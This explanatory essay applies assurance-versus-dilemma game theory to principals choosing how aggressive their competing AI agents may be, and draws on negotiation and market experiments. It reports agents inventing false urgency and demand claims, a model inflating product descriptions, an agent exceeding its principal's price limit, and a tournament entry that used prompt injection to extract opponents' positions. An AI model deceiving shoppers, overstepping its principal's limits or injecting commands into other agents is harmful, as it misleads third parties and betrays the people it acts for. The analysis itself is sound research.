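# Telling assurance preferences from dilemma preferences among users of AI agents

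## Two reasons for wanting an aggressive AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as writing a product listing, answering emails or haggling over a price. People and firms have begun to use agents in markets where they compete for the same sales, and they have to decide how aggressive their agents may be. Some want an aggressive agent as protection against competitors who have one, and would give theirs up if the competitors did the same. Others would keep theirs even then, because an aggressive agent earns most when nobody else has one. Game theorists call the first situation an assurance problem and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The two can look identical from outside, but an agreement to give up aggressive agents would satisfy everyone in an assurance problem, while everyone in a dilemma would be tempted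 to break it.

If ten shops sell the same blender online, each through an agent that chats with shoppers and settles the price, any of these agents can falsely tell a shopper that only two blenders remain or that the price goes up tonight. Agents can learn such tactics without anyone scripting them. In *EvoEmo* (2025), an experiment that optimized the emotional tactics of negotiating agents, seller agents learned to threaten a price rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and to make false claims about demand. A shopper who believes such a claim buys at once and perhaps pays too much, and the other nine shops lose a customer they might have won.

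### Who is who, and what counts as aggressive

Each shop is its agent's principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. The other nine shops are its rivals, meaning principals competing for the same gain. The shopper is a third party, someone outside the contest whom an agent's conduct may harm. An aggressive agent pursues its principal's gain through specified conduct that harms others, which here is creating false urgency. A restrained agent also serves its principal, but without that conduct. It can still cut the price, praise the blender and turn down a low offer.

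The conduct must be specified because "aggressive" on its own could mean anything from a firm opening bid to fraud. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) provides a workable list. The study classified 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a year-long simulation. Its codebook counts artificial urgency as manipulation and lists it beside threats, false factual claims and price-fixing, but it never flags an agent for raising or cutting prices on its own initiative. By that standard, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. A count of "tough" emails would have included a good deal of ordinary competition. A survey that asks firms whether they want "an aggressive agent" has the same problem, because some managers will take the phrase to mean hard bargaining and others will take it to include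 lying.

Another reason to name the conduct is that the same order produces very different conduct in different models. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, built markets in which ten real data tools competed for the same buyers. An agent for each tool rewrote its description in at most 300 characters, and buyers' agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. Every selling agent got the same one-sentence objective, to be selected more often. With four of the five models, the final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, they averaged 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram. When the researchers added one sentence asking the agents to claim only what their tool returns, Gemini's descriptions were only mildly inflated in a rerun on Amazon.

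So an agent's conduct is poor evidence of what its principal wants. Two vendors could have ended up with the same exaggerating agent because neither thought about adding that sentence, even if one would gladly have added it and the other would have refused. The vendors differ in how they value the outcomes.

### Four values and two orderings

Suppose for now that all rivals act alike. A principal then faces four possible outcomes, and the letters T, R, P and S stand for their values to the principal. The letters come from research on the prisoner's dilemma, where they abbreviate temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, as Ng, Au and Lai (2024) explain in *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas*. The numbers below are illustrative and measure overall value to the principal, including any concern for fairness or reputation as well as the gains themselves.

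| Principal's agent | Rivals' agents | Value | Dilemma preference | Assurance preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Restrained | T | 10 | 6 |
| Restrained | Restrained | R | 8 | 8 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | P | 4 | 4 |
| Restrained | Aggressive | S | 1 | 1 |

A dilemma preference is the ordering T > R > P > S. A shop with these values wants an aggressive agent whether its rivals are aggressive (4 rather than 1) or restrained (10 rather than 8). It would still prefer all ten shops to be restrained (8) than all ten to be aggressive (4).

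An assurance preference requires R > T, P > S and R > P. Against aggressive rivals, this shop also values aggression at 4 (P) and restraint at 1 (S), so it chooses aggression. Against restrained rivals, it values aggression at 6 (T) and restraint at 8 (R), so it chooses restraint.

Suppose both shops are in a market where every agent already invents urgency. Both send aggressive agents, and both would lose 3 by stopping alone (P − S) and gain 4 if everyone stopped. They differ only in T, the value of being aggressive while rivals are restrained. The gain from lone aggression, T − R, is +2 for the shop with the dilemma preference and −2 for the other. Neither shop has restrained rivals in this market, so watching what they do today won't reveal the difference.

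Principals' support for a common rule does little to show which preference they have either. Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a magazine report on why professional hockey players didn't wear helmets. One player admitted that going without was foolish, said he did it because the others did, and thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. That sounds like an assurance preference. But the report also said that many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and a player who believes this has a reason to take his off when everyone else keeps theirs on. He too might welcome a rule. Wanting a rule for all shows that R exceeds P, which is true under both preferences.

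### Isolation and assurance, greed and fear

Amartya Sen drew this distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), while studying how much a society should save and invest for the future. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) restates the two games. In Sen's "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each player does better by breaking a rule whatever the others do, though all would prefer general compliance to general defection. In his "assurance problem", complying is a player's best reply if, and only if, all the others comply.

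The change alters which states of the market can last. An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody can improve on by changing their own choice alone. If all ten shops are restrained, a shop with the dilemma numbers gains 2 by switching to aggression, so universal restraint won't last unless something else sustains it. A shop with the assurance numbers would lose 2 by switching, so it stays restrained. If all ten shops are aggressive, neither kind will switch, because a shop that switched alone would lose 3. Shops with assurance preferences therefore have two equilibria, and they can remain in the one worth 4 each even though the one worth 8 each would be just as stable. They stay there because they doubt one another. Each restrains its agent only if it thinks its rivals' restraint is likely enough, above a belief threshold that depends on the four values. Schelling similarly distinguishes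 improvements that enforce themselves once everybody confidently expects them from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each choice conditional on the rest.

The assurance ordering has since had several names. With the numbers above, the ordering is R > T > P > S, which *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* lists as the stag hunt game. The definition does not specify whether T is above or below P, so the stag hunt is a common form of assurance preference but not the only one.

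Psychologists call the difference T − R "greed" and the difference P − S "fear". Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) apply these terms to cooperation among organizations in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, and specify that they mean differences between payoffs, not states of mind. A firm can have a positive T − R even if its managers feel no greed, or if they think they owe the extra sale to their shareholders.

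Sorting principals into fearful ones and greedy ones is a common mistake, because a principal can have both motives. In the running example, both shops are equally afraid of being the only honest seller in the market, but only the shop with the dilemma preference is also greedy. An interviewer who finds that a shop has this fear therefore can't yet tell which preference it holds.

Researchers often rescale the two differences, but the plain differences are safer for telling the preferences apart. Ng and colleagues give the psychologist Harris's standard indices, which are meant for prisoner's dilemmas: fear is (P − S)/(T − S) and greed is (T − R)/(T − S). The fear index is 0.33 for the dilemma numbers and 0.60 for the assurance numbers, although the loss from lone restraint is 3 in each. The index is higher for the assurance numbers only because T, which is in the denominator, is smaller.

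The sizes of greed and fear matter as well as their signs. In an experiment by Ng and colleagues, 146 students in Hong Kong played dilemmas in groups of three to six, all with money payoffs in the order T > R > P > S. In half of the games analysed, greed was only about 2% of the span from S to T and fear about 58%; in the other half, these proportions were reversed. Students cooperated 24.8% of the time in the fear-heavy games and 12.9% in the greed-heavy ones. Those who expected most of their group to cooperate also cooperated more in the fear-heavy games, but those with low expectations cooperated more in the greed-heavy ones. So when people earn almost nothing extra by defecting alone, they behave much as an assurance preference would lead them to, and a slight non-monetary dislike of cheating would be enough to give them one.

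### Other orderings

Some principals have neither assurance nor dilemma preferences, and a study that offers only those two categories will misclassify them. T − R and P − S can each be positive or negative. If both are negative, the principal prefers restraint whatever its rivals do. For example, raising S from 1 to 5 in the assurance numbers gives a shop that will not lie to customers even while the other nine do. If T − R is positive and P − S is negative, the principal wants to do the opposite of what its rivals do. This could happen once every shop has a fake countdown and shoppers have learned to ignore them, because a shop that drops its countdown may then stand out. Schelling finds all four patterns (always restraint, always aggression, matching the other side, and doing the opposite) when he replaces his individuals with two equal blocs that each choose as a unit.

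The comparison of R with P is separate from both, and easier to forget. Rivals may all prefer general aggression to general restraint because the harm falls on somebody else. If false urgency stops shoppers from comparing prices, all ten shops may sell at a better margin. If P in the dilemma numbers rises from 4 to 9, the shop still chooses aggression whatever its rivals do, but it no longer wants a truce. Hammond notes the corresponding case in Sen's game, where it is best for everybody to deviate and the paradox "completely disappears", but then assumes that this case does not occur. In the shop example, this outcome is no problem for the shops, but it is worse for the shoppers.

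A question about conditional choices alone cannot distinguish a shop with an assurance preference from one with T = 6, R = 8, P = 9 and S = 1. Both restrain their agents only if their rivals do the same, but the second shop would rather all the agents lied. It would restrain its agent if it were assured that its rivals would restrain theirs, but if it had a say in the rules, it would vote to have none.

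Tang and colleagues come close to showing that P > R for some principals in a market. Four of the ten tools on each platform could answer fewer than a tenth of the buyers' questions, and no buyer chose them under the vendors' own descriptions. Under severe inflation, these weak tools won between 867 and 1,926 of the 7,200 choices in each market, while the most capable Amazon tool's share fell from about 63% to 11%. If vendors care about being chosen, the vendor of a weak tool gains when every description exaggerates and the vendor of the best tool loses, so the same market can contain principals with P > R and principals with R > P. The experiment doesn't measure T or S in the same way, because all ten sellers in a market ran on the same model and no seller was aggressive while the others were restrained, or the reverse.

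Price-fixing reverses the usual labels. In one of the emails that Li and colleagues collected, an agent invites a competitor to align prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Game theorists would call keeping to such a deal cooperation, but it is aggressive by the definition above because customers pay the higher prices. A seller would typically prefer everyone fixing prices to no one doing so (P > R), but would most like to undercut the others (S > P) and would lose by holding the high price alone (R > T). It would therefore choose restraint whatever the others did, while wishing that all sellers, itself included, could be bound to fix prices. Schelling notes more generally in a footnote that the people who need to organize a disciplined choice may be conspirators setting up a monopoly, in which case outsiders have no reason to wish them success.

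Spite can also make a player prefer P to R. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game (2016)* places several types of player on a single scale by adding a private premium, positive or negative, to the value of mutual cooperation. With the dilemma numbers, a premium above 2 raises R above T and produces what the paper calls "assurance game preferences". A premium below −4 lowers R below P, which makes the player spiteful. The premium changes only R, so S always stays below P. A shop that refuses to lie even when refusing leaves it worse off therefore has no exact place on the scale, and a study that used only this scale would record it as an extreme case of assurance.

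### Many rivals

The four letters cover only the cases where all the rivals act alike, which will seldom happen with ten shops. Let q be the share of rivals whose agents are restrained, A(q) the value of an aggressive agent to the principal, and B(q) the value of a restrained one. Then T = A(1), R = B(1), P = A(0) and S = B(0). Schelling draws A and B as curves and uses their shapes to identify the problem. In his many-person dilemma, the curve for aggression is above the curve for restraint at every q, and both rise as q increases.

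Straight lines between the end points are the simplest assumption. Restraint is then worth 1 + 7q under both preferences. Aggression is worth 4 + 6q under the dilemma preference and 4 + 2q under the assurance preference. For a shop with nine rivals this gives:

| Restrained rivals, of nine | Restraint (both preferences) | Aggression (dilemma) | Aggression (assurance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
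| 4 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

The shop with the dilemma preference prefers aggression in every row. The shop with the assurance preference switches from aggression to restraint when the number of restrained rivals rises from five to six, since the lines cross at q = 0.6.

Schelling also defines a number k, the size of the smallest group whose members do better by restraining themselves together than if everyone were aggressive. Here k is 5, since a restrained shop with four restrained rivals gets 4.1 and universal aggression gives it 4. Because k depends only on the value of restraint and on P, it is the same for both preferences. A pact of k shops is worth having, but it may not last. A pact of five would unravel under either preference because each member could get more by leaving (6.7 or 4.9, depending on the preference).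 A pact of seven holds by itself if the shops have assurance preferences, but if they have dilemma preferences, no pact does, even one of all ten.

Sen's own assurance problem is stricter. In Hammond's version of it, aggression is better at every share of compliance below 1, and the value of complying jumps upward only when everyone complies. The isolation paradox and the assurance problem then differ only in whether restraint or aggression is worth more at q = 1, which is again the sign of T − R. But two shops with the same T, R, P and S can still choose differently when only some rivals are restrained. If eight of nine rivals are restrained, the shop with straight-line values restrains its agent, while a shop with Sen's values does not.

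Hammond and Schelling both assume identical players, which keeps the algebra manageable but is plainly false of most markets. Some shops may restrain their agents only if six rivals do, some only if all nine do, and some never will. Principals may also interpret "if your rivals held back" differently. One might imagine a binding rule that covers every seller, while another imagines a few well-meaning firms and many that cheat. Unless the question states what share of rivals hold back, their answers may differ even if their preferences are the same.

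## Measuring what aggression earns against restrained and aggressive rivals

The blender shop's values of 10, 8, 4 and 1 are illustrations. A researcher can replace them with measured earnings by running the same market many times with AI agents and changing only which agents are aggressive. The same experiment with human salespeople would be slow and expensive, and the salespeople would remember earlier rounds. T, R, P and S here stand for money alone, which is only part of what a principal values, since some shopkeepers would give up money to avoid lying.

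### Setting up the market

The researcher first fixes the goods and what they are worth to each side. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), a study of bargaining between language models, the seller has a private production cost and the buyer has a private limit on the price. The seller earns the price minus the cost, and the buyer earns the limit minus the price. If a blender costs the shop $40 and a shopper would pay up to $70, a sale at $60 earns the shop $20 and the shopper $10. A conversation that ends without a sale should count as zero, because leaving out the zeros overstates the average earnings of any tactic that drives shoppers away. *PieArena* (2026) also fixes the payoffs in advance, using business-school cases, and includes more than 25,000 negotiations between agents.

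Profit is a better measure than share of sales. If a fixed number of shoppers each buy one blender, the ten shops' average share is 10% whether all are restrained or all are aggressive. R then equals P by arithmetic, and the researcher misses anything aggression costs the shops as a group, such as refunds.

The two instructions should differ only in the specified conduct. Both can tell the agent to make as much profit as possible and allow the same ordinary sales tactics, while one permits false claims about stock and deadlines and the other forbids them. Ready-made personas usually differ in too many ways. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) uses seven, including a cunning one and a cooperative one that favours empathy over persuasion. If the cunning agent earned more than the cooperative one, the extra might come from deception or from bargaining harder.

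The researcher then has to check that the agents follow the instructions. Tang and colleagues' Gemini sellers made false claims without being told to, and agents also overstep explicit limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that committed to $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. The researcher should therefore read the transcripts, or have a model classify them, and count how often false urgency occurs under each instruction. If it occurs in 60% of "aggressive" conversations and 10% of "restrained" ones, the instruction changed the conduct in only about half of them, and the difference in earnings will probably understate the effect of false urgency.

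Everything else should stay the same, including the model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, separates the effects of model capability, provider and prompt. It also varies which side makes the first offer. Otherwise, the effect of going first could be mistaken for an effect of style.

### Four mixes of agents

Four kinds of market fill in the payoff table for one shop:

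1. All ten agents are restrained, and the shop earns R.
2. All ten are aggressive, and it earns P.
3. Its agent is aggressive and the other nine are restrained, and it earns T.
4. Its agent is restrained and the other nine are aggressive, and it earns S.

To do this for every shop, the researcher makes each one the odd one out in turn. A full set has two uniform markets and ten of each mixed kind, or 22 in total. If the shops differ, as Tang and colleagues' strong and weak tools did, an average over all ten may not describe any of them, so each shop needs its own table.

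It is tempting to run only the two uniform markets. Suppose every shop earns 8 when all are restrained and 4 when all are aggressive. That looks like proof that aggression doesn't pay, but the comparison changes the shop's own agent and its nine rivals' agents at the same time. The total change has two parts:

P − R = (T − R) + (P − T)

The first part is what the shop gains by becoming aggressive alone, and the second is what it loses when its rivals follow. The parts are +2 and −6 with the dilemma numbers, and −2 and −2 with the assurance numbers. Both pairs add up to −4, so the uniform markets would look the same for the two shops.

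A subtler mistake is to run the third market and compare the aggressive shop with its restrained neighbours. The neighbours no longer earn R, because one of their rivals is aggressive. Each has eight restrained rivals out of nine, so with the straight-line values it earns about 7.2 instead of 8.

| Comparison | What it measures | Dilemma | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aggressive, minus all restrained | P − R | −4 | −4 |
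| Shop aggressive alone, minus all restrained | T − R | +2 | −2 |
| All aggressive, minus shop restrained alone | P − S | +3 | +3 |
| Lone aggressive shop, minus its neighbours in the same market | T minus about 7.2 | +2.8 | −1.2 |

The error in the last row can make a loss look like a gain. If T were 7.5, the shop would lose 0.5 by becoming aggressive alone, but it would still earn 0.3 more than its neighbours, so a shopkeeper who compared its earnings with theirs would think the tactic was working.

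*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, an older study of AI players in the board game Diplomacy, put between one and six agents that could negotiate into seven-player games and filled the remaining seats with agents that could not communicate. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the others. The payoff table requires varying the mix of players in this way, but the ratio compares two kinds of player within the same games, so it does not measure what one player would gain by switching from one kind to the other.

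Luck also makes T − R hard to measure. Suppose the true gain from lone aggression is $10 a week, and the difference between paired runs of the market has a standard deviation of $50. The researcher would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Sending the same simulated shoppers to the shops in the same order in both runs should reduce the number of pairs needed. If the confidence interval around T − R still includes zero, the researcher cannot tell from the money payoffs which ordering the shop faces.

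### Project Deal and Project Swap

The best-known experiment with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week market among 69 employees of the company, which makes the Claude models. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into each agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. In the market whose trades people carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

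Some participants wanted a friendly agent, while others wanted a tough one, like the man who told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43, so a gap at least that large would appear 43% of the time if the instructions made no difference). The items they sold went for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference shrank to $0.95 (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more (p = 0.778).

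The experiment could have missed effects large enough to matter to a trader. The 95% interval for aggressive buyers, calculated from the p-value, runs from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more, and the median item cost only $12. That range includes a saving of $2.45, which is what buyers saved when their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 instead of the weaker Haiku 4.5.

The larger problem is that participants chose their own instructions. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Opus, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Haiku, so the researchers could compare how the same person's agent did with each model. But each person's instructions stayed the same in all four runs, so the researchers could estimate the effect of aggressive instructions only by comparing different people. Those who asked for a hard bargainer may have owned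 better things or been less eager to sell them, and the asking prices suggest that they did differ from the rest.

Keeping the instructions the same also kept the mix of aggressive and friendly agents the same. The estimates therefore describe aggression against whatever mix the volunteers happened to produce, and they cannot separate T − R from P − S. Claude judged from the interviews who had asked for aggressive bargaining. That label did not mean bluffing or false urgency, and a low opening offer is ordinary competition by the standard set for the blender shops. Project Deal is some evidence against a large return to hard haggling among colleagues, but it is little evidence about what a shop would earn by lying to strangers.

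In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each offered a book they no longer wanted, and their agents traded on open floors. Anthropic then reran every floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. It again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Agents instructed to be tough and unsparing apparently still had a slight advantage in results. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported this finding from a *Financial Times* story. It gave neither the size of the advantage nor the mix of agents on the floor, and the meaning of the advantage depends on that mix. If one tough agent traded among cooperative ones, the advantage estimates T − R. If whole floors became tough together, it estimates P − R, and a positive figure would mean that the participants were better off when everybody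 bargained hard.

According to 凤凰网, some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that every agent could bring a book home. A restrained agent in the blender market would not do that, because it still serves its own principal. Part of the tough agents' advantage may therefore have come from not making such sacrifices. There may also have been little to gain from any bargaining style. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs of books, against 50% for guessing, and Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to what agents did not know about their principals.

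### Tournaments between negotiating agents

Simulated tournaments don't involve real goods, but they allow far more negotiations. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers chose partly because it followed instructions closely. Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, meaning assertive, competitive bargaining.

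Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but the two sides together created less value. Warm agents earned less per deal but reached more deals, and they did better overall in the lease and job negotiations, where the sides could trade one issue against another. A later version of *Advancing AI Negotiations*, with more than 180,000 negotiations, associates warmth with better results on all the main measures and still finds dominant agents especially effective at claiming value.

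In a negotiation between two agents, each agent's counterpart is also its rival, because both compete for the same gain. A round robin therefore contains all four combinations of aggressive and restrained agents. The published regressions do not separate these combinations, because they predict an agent's result only from its own warmth and dominance, averaging over all its opponents. If half of the opponents are restrained, the average gain from aggression is half of T − R plus half of P − S, which is 2.5 with the dilemma numbers and 0.5 with the assurance numbers. Both are positive, so finding that dominance improves results on average does not show whether it helps against restrained opponents.

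Adding the opponent's style would fix this. Let *a* be 1 if an agent is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained, and let *b* be the same for its opponent. The researcher then fits

earnings = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

An agent gains T − R = c₁ by being aggressive against a restrained rival, and loses P − S = c₁ + c₃ by being restrained against an aggressive one. The tournament records contain the data needed to estimate both, since the instructions to both agents in each negotiation are known. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for an interaction between an agent's own warmth and its own dominance, not between the two agents' aggression, and found nothing significant.

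Dominance is also a poor stand-in for aggression as defined for the shops, because in the transcripts it appeared as fewer hedges and more direct questions. One entry did use a tactic that most people would call unfair. It made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions through prompt injection, which means planting commands in a message so that the other side's model obeys them. It claimed more value than any other agent. If few other entrants tried this, its score is close to T for prompt injection. Estimating T − R properly would also require the score of the same instructions without the injection, because its entrant worked for a company that sells AI negotiation and may have written an agent that negotiates well without it.

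How well the same entry did depends on which payoff is measured. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%, which hurt its overall standing because the contest's ranking counted those ratings as well as the value claimed. The agent with the best combined performance prepared at length before each negotiation and guarded its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' ratings. The injection might be the better choice for a firm that will never meet the other side again, but a firm that relies on repeat business could have T below R for the same tactic.

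Other large simulations compare models. On December 5, 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) announced work by Yale researchers on which of five leading models comes out ahead when two agents bargain, and why. In the retail negotiations that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more. But a stronger model's winnings do not show what it would gain or lose by bluffing, so a ranking of models provides no values for the four cells of the payoff table.

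### When principals overrate aggression

Some principals may want an aggressive agent because they are wrong about what it earns. Many entrants in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament wrongly assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms, but their negotiations were more likely to end without a deal. Dominance did raise earnings within completed deals, so the entrants were partly right, but they seem to have underestimated how many deals their agents would lose by being cold.

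Such a mistake can make an assurance preference look like a dilemma preference. If the owner of the shop whose T is really 6 and whose R is 8 believes that T is 10, the shop will send an aggressive agent whatever its rivals do, and the owner will sincerely say that it wants the advantage. The owner may also overestimate the danger of restraint, believing that a restrained shop among aggressive ones would earn 1 when it would really earn 5. The shop is then defending itself against a loss that does not exist. With the other assurance values unchanged, it would earn more with restraint whatever its rivals did.

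Principals may not correct these beliefs through experience, because they mostly see the deals that went through. Suppose an aggressive agent makes $25 on each sale and sells to 50 of 100 shoppers, while a restrained one makes $20 and sells to 70. The restrained agent earns $1,400 and the aggressive one $1,250, but the aggressive agent makes more on each sale the principal sees.

Project Deal gives another reason for doubt. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. The two models' deals scored 4.05 and 4.06 for fairness on a seven-point scale. Many participants missed a disadvantage that Anthropic could measure in dollars, even though they had seen the results of all four runs side by side, which a shopkeeper never does. A smaller loss from an agent's tactics could go unnoticed for years.

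A researcher can test for mistaken beliefs by asking principals to forecast earnings in the four markets, with a bonus for accuracy, before showing them the results. The researcher can then compare the T − R implied by each principal's forecasts with the measured T − R. After seeing the results, the principals choose again. Suppose a principal expected T to be 10 and learns that it is 6. If she now wants restraint as long as rivals are restrained, she had an assurance preference that her mistaken forecast hid. If she accepts the measured figure and still wants to be the only aggressive seller, she must value something besides the earnings.

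An owner who doesn't change course may also distrust the simulation, sometimes with good reason. Real shoppers learn to ignore countdowns and warn one another, but simulated shoppers who start afresh in every run do neither. The tournament also consisted of single encounters. Better information won't always favour restraint, either. An entrant who had never thought of using prompt injection would learn from the tournament that prompt injection claimed more value than anything else.

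## Why money payoffs do not settle what principals prefer

Two shopkeepers can agree on what every kind of agent earns and still want different agents, because money is only part of what they care about. One may dislike taking sales from a neighbour who plays fair, which can turn a dilemma in money into an assurance preference. The other may enjoy beating that neighbour, which can turn an assurance game in money into a dilemma preference. Simple algebra is enough to work out how strong each attitude must be to change the preference.

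### Disliking an unfair lead

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition, and cooperation*, argued that many puzzling results in economic experiments make sense if some people care about equity. In their model, people dislike earning more than others, and dislike earning less at least as much. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, write the two-player version as follows:

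- when ahead, value = own earnings − β × lead
- when behind, value = own earnings − α × shortfall

Here α is at least as large as β, and neither is negative.

Suppose the blender market has only two shops, and let T, R, P and S stand for money. If both shops restrain their agents, they earn the same, so each values that outcome at R. A lone aggressor earns T while its rival earns S, so it values the outcome at T − β(T − S). It prefers mutual restraint when

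R > T − β(T − S), or β > (T − R)/(T − S).

The fraction, which is the same as Harris's greed index, divides the money gained by lone aggression by the gap it creates. With the dilemma numbers it is 2/9, or about 0.22. A shopkeeper with a β of 0.3 values lone aggression at 10 − 2.7 = 7.3, which is less than the 8 she gets from mutual restraint. The other comparisons keep their direction. R still exceeds P because neither outcome involves a gap, and lone restraint becomes even worse because it leaves her behind. She therefore has an assurance preference even though the money payoffs form a dilemma.

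A fair-minded shopkeeper may still send an aggressive agent. If her α is zero, she restrains her agent only if she thinks her rival is more than 81% likely to do the same. If her α is 0.5, being the only honest seller hurts her more, and the threshold rises to 91%. With ordinary doubts about her rival, she would therefore act just like a selfish shopkeeper.

Fairness towards rivals also has less effect when there are more of them, because each loses less to a single aggressor. With nine restrained rivals and the straight-line values, a lone aggressor earns 10 while the others earn about 7.2 each. The lead is 2.8 instead of 9, so β has to exceed 0.72, compared with 0.36 for two rivals and 0.46 for three.

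None of this accounts for the shopper. A shopkeeper may dislike lying to customers, whatever her rivals do. If that dislike lowers her payoff from lying by 2.5, T falls from 10 to 7.5 and P from 4 to 1.5, which gives her an assurance preference. A reduction of less than 2 would leave the dilemma in place, and one of more than 3 would make her choose restraint even against aggressive rivals. This motive doesn't weaken as the number of rivals grows.

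### Wanting to beat rivals

Now suppose a shopkeeper likes being ahead, so she values an outcome at her earnings plus γ times her lead. With the assurance payoffs and one rival, lone aggression is worth 6 + 5γ to her, and mutual restraint is worth 8. If γ is above 0.4, she prefers lone aggression, giving up 2 in money to finish 5 ahead. The market is still an assurance problem in money, but for her it is a dilemma.

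The number of rivals matters even more here. With two restrained rivals, the aggressor's lead shrinks to 1.5, and γ has to exceed 1.33 for aggression to be attractive. With nine, the aggressor earns 6 and the others about 7.2, so she falls behind and no positive γ could make aggression attractive. A concern for rank is therefore most likely to produce a dilemma in a market with one or two close competitors. It can also lead a shopkeeper to keep a tactic that she knows loses her money, as long as it leaves her ahead of her neighbours.

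### How people choose when the money is a dilemma

Miettinen and colleagues tested the fairness model, along with five others, on 96 students in Zurich. The students played a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. T was 50 points, R was 30, P was 10 and S was 5. Under the strategy method, each student chose a first move and a response to each possible first move. A student responding to a known move has no reason to fear exploitation, so the responses come close to showing the signs of T − R and P − S in the student's own values.

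If the students had cared only about money, all of them would have defected whatever the first mover did, and 45 (47%) did so. But 36 (38%) showed the assurance pattern, cooperating if the first mover had cooperated and defecting otherwise. In the Fehr and Schmidt model, this pattern requires a β of at least 4/9. Nine students always cooperated, and six did the opposite of the first mover.

First moves were a poorer guide to preferences than second moves. Of the 36 students with the assurance pattern, 33 cooperated when moving first, but so did 13 of the 45 who always defected when moving second. A selfish player can sensibly cooperate first if she expects the other player to return it. Students with the assurance pattern expected 67% of others to return cooperation, while those who always defected when moving second expected 35%. The actual figure was 47%.

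The researchers then counted how many students each model could fully account for, given the students' stated beliefs. They fitted one set of weights to each of the four response patterns. A flexible model can fit almost anything, so they also calculated a score that subtracts the share of possible results the model allows.

| Model | What the player cares about | Students explained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
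| Self-interest | Own money | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | The other's money too, whoever is ahead | 40% | 0.02 |
| Inequality aversion | Gaps in either direction | 53% | 0.28 |
| Conditional welfare | The other's money, especially if the other is behind | 76% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | The same, but less after the other defects | 76% | 0.26 |
| Homo moralis | What would happen if everyone acted alike | 70% | 0.33 |

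Self-interest clearly fits badly, but no other model clearly fits best. Homo moralis has the best score here, while conditional welfare and reciprocity did best when the researchers used a standard statistical fit with the same four groups. Inequality aversion cannot explain the 15 students who answered defection with cooperation. Each student played only once, and the analysis does not account for attitudes to risk. So β is a reasonable measure of how much money someone will give up to avoid exploiting a cooperative partner, but it doesn't show why.

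The reason people cooperate matters when there are many rivals. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (*The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, 2022) attribute conditional cooperation in group experiments to following a norm rather than to inequality aversion. A dislike of unequal payoffs restrains a shopkeeper less as the harm from dishonest selling spreads over more competitors, but a shopkeeper who follows a norm of honest selling may follow it just as closely among ten shops as among two.

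### Changing the money changes the preference

Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, gave eight different dilemmas to each of 106 online workers and 143 University of Nottingham students, who learned no results until the end. R was always 500 points. The inequality model predicts that fewer people will match the first mover's choice as the β needed to do so, (T − R)/(T − S), rises.

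| T | P | S | β needed | Online workers who matched | Students who matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
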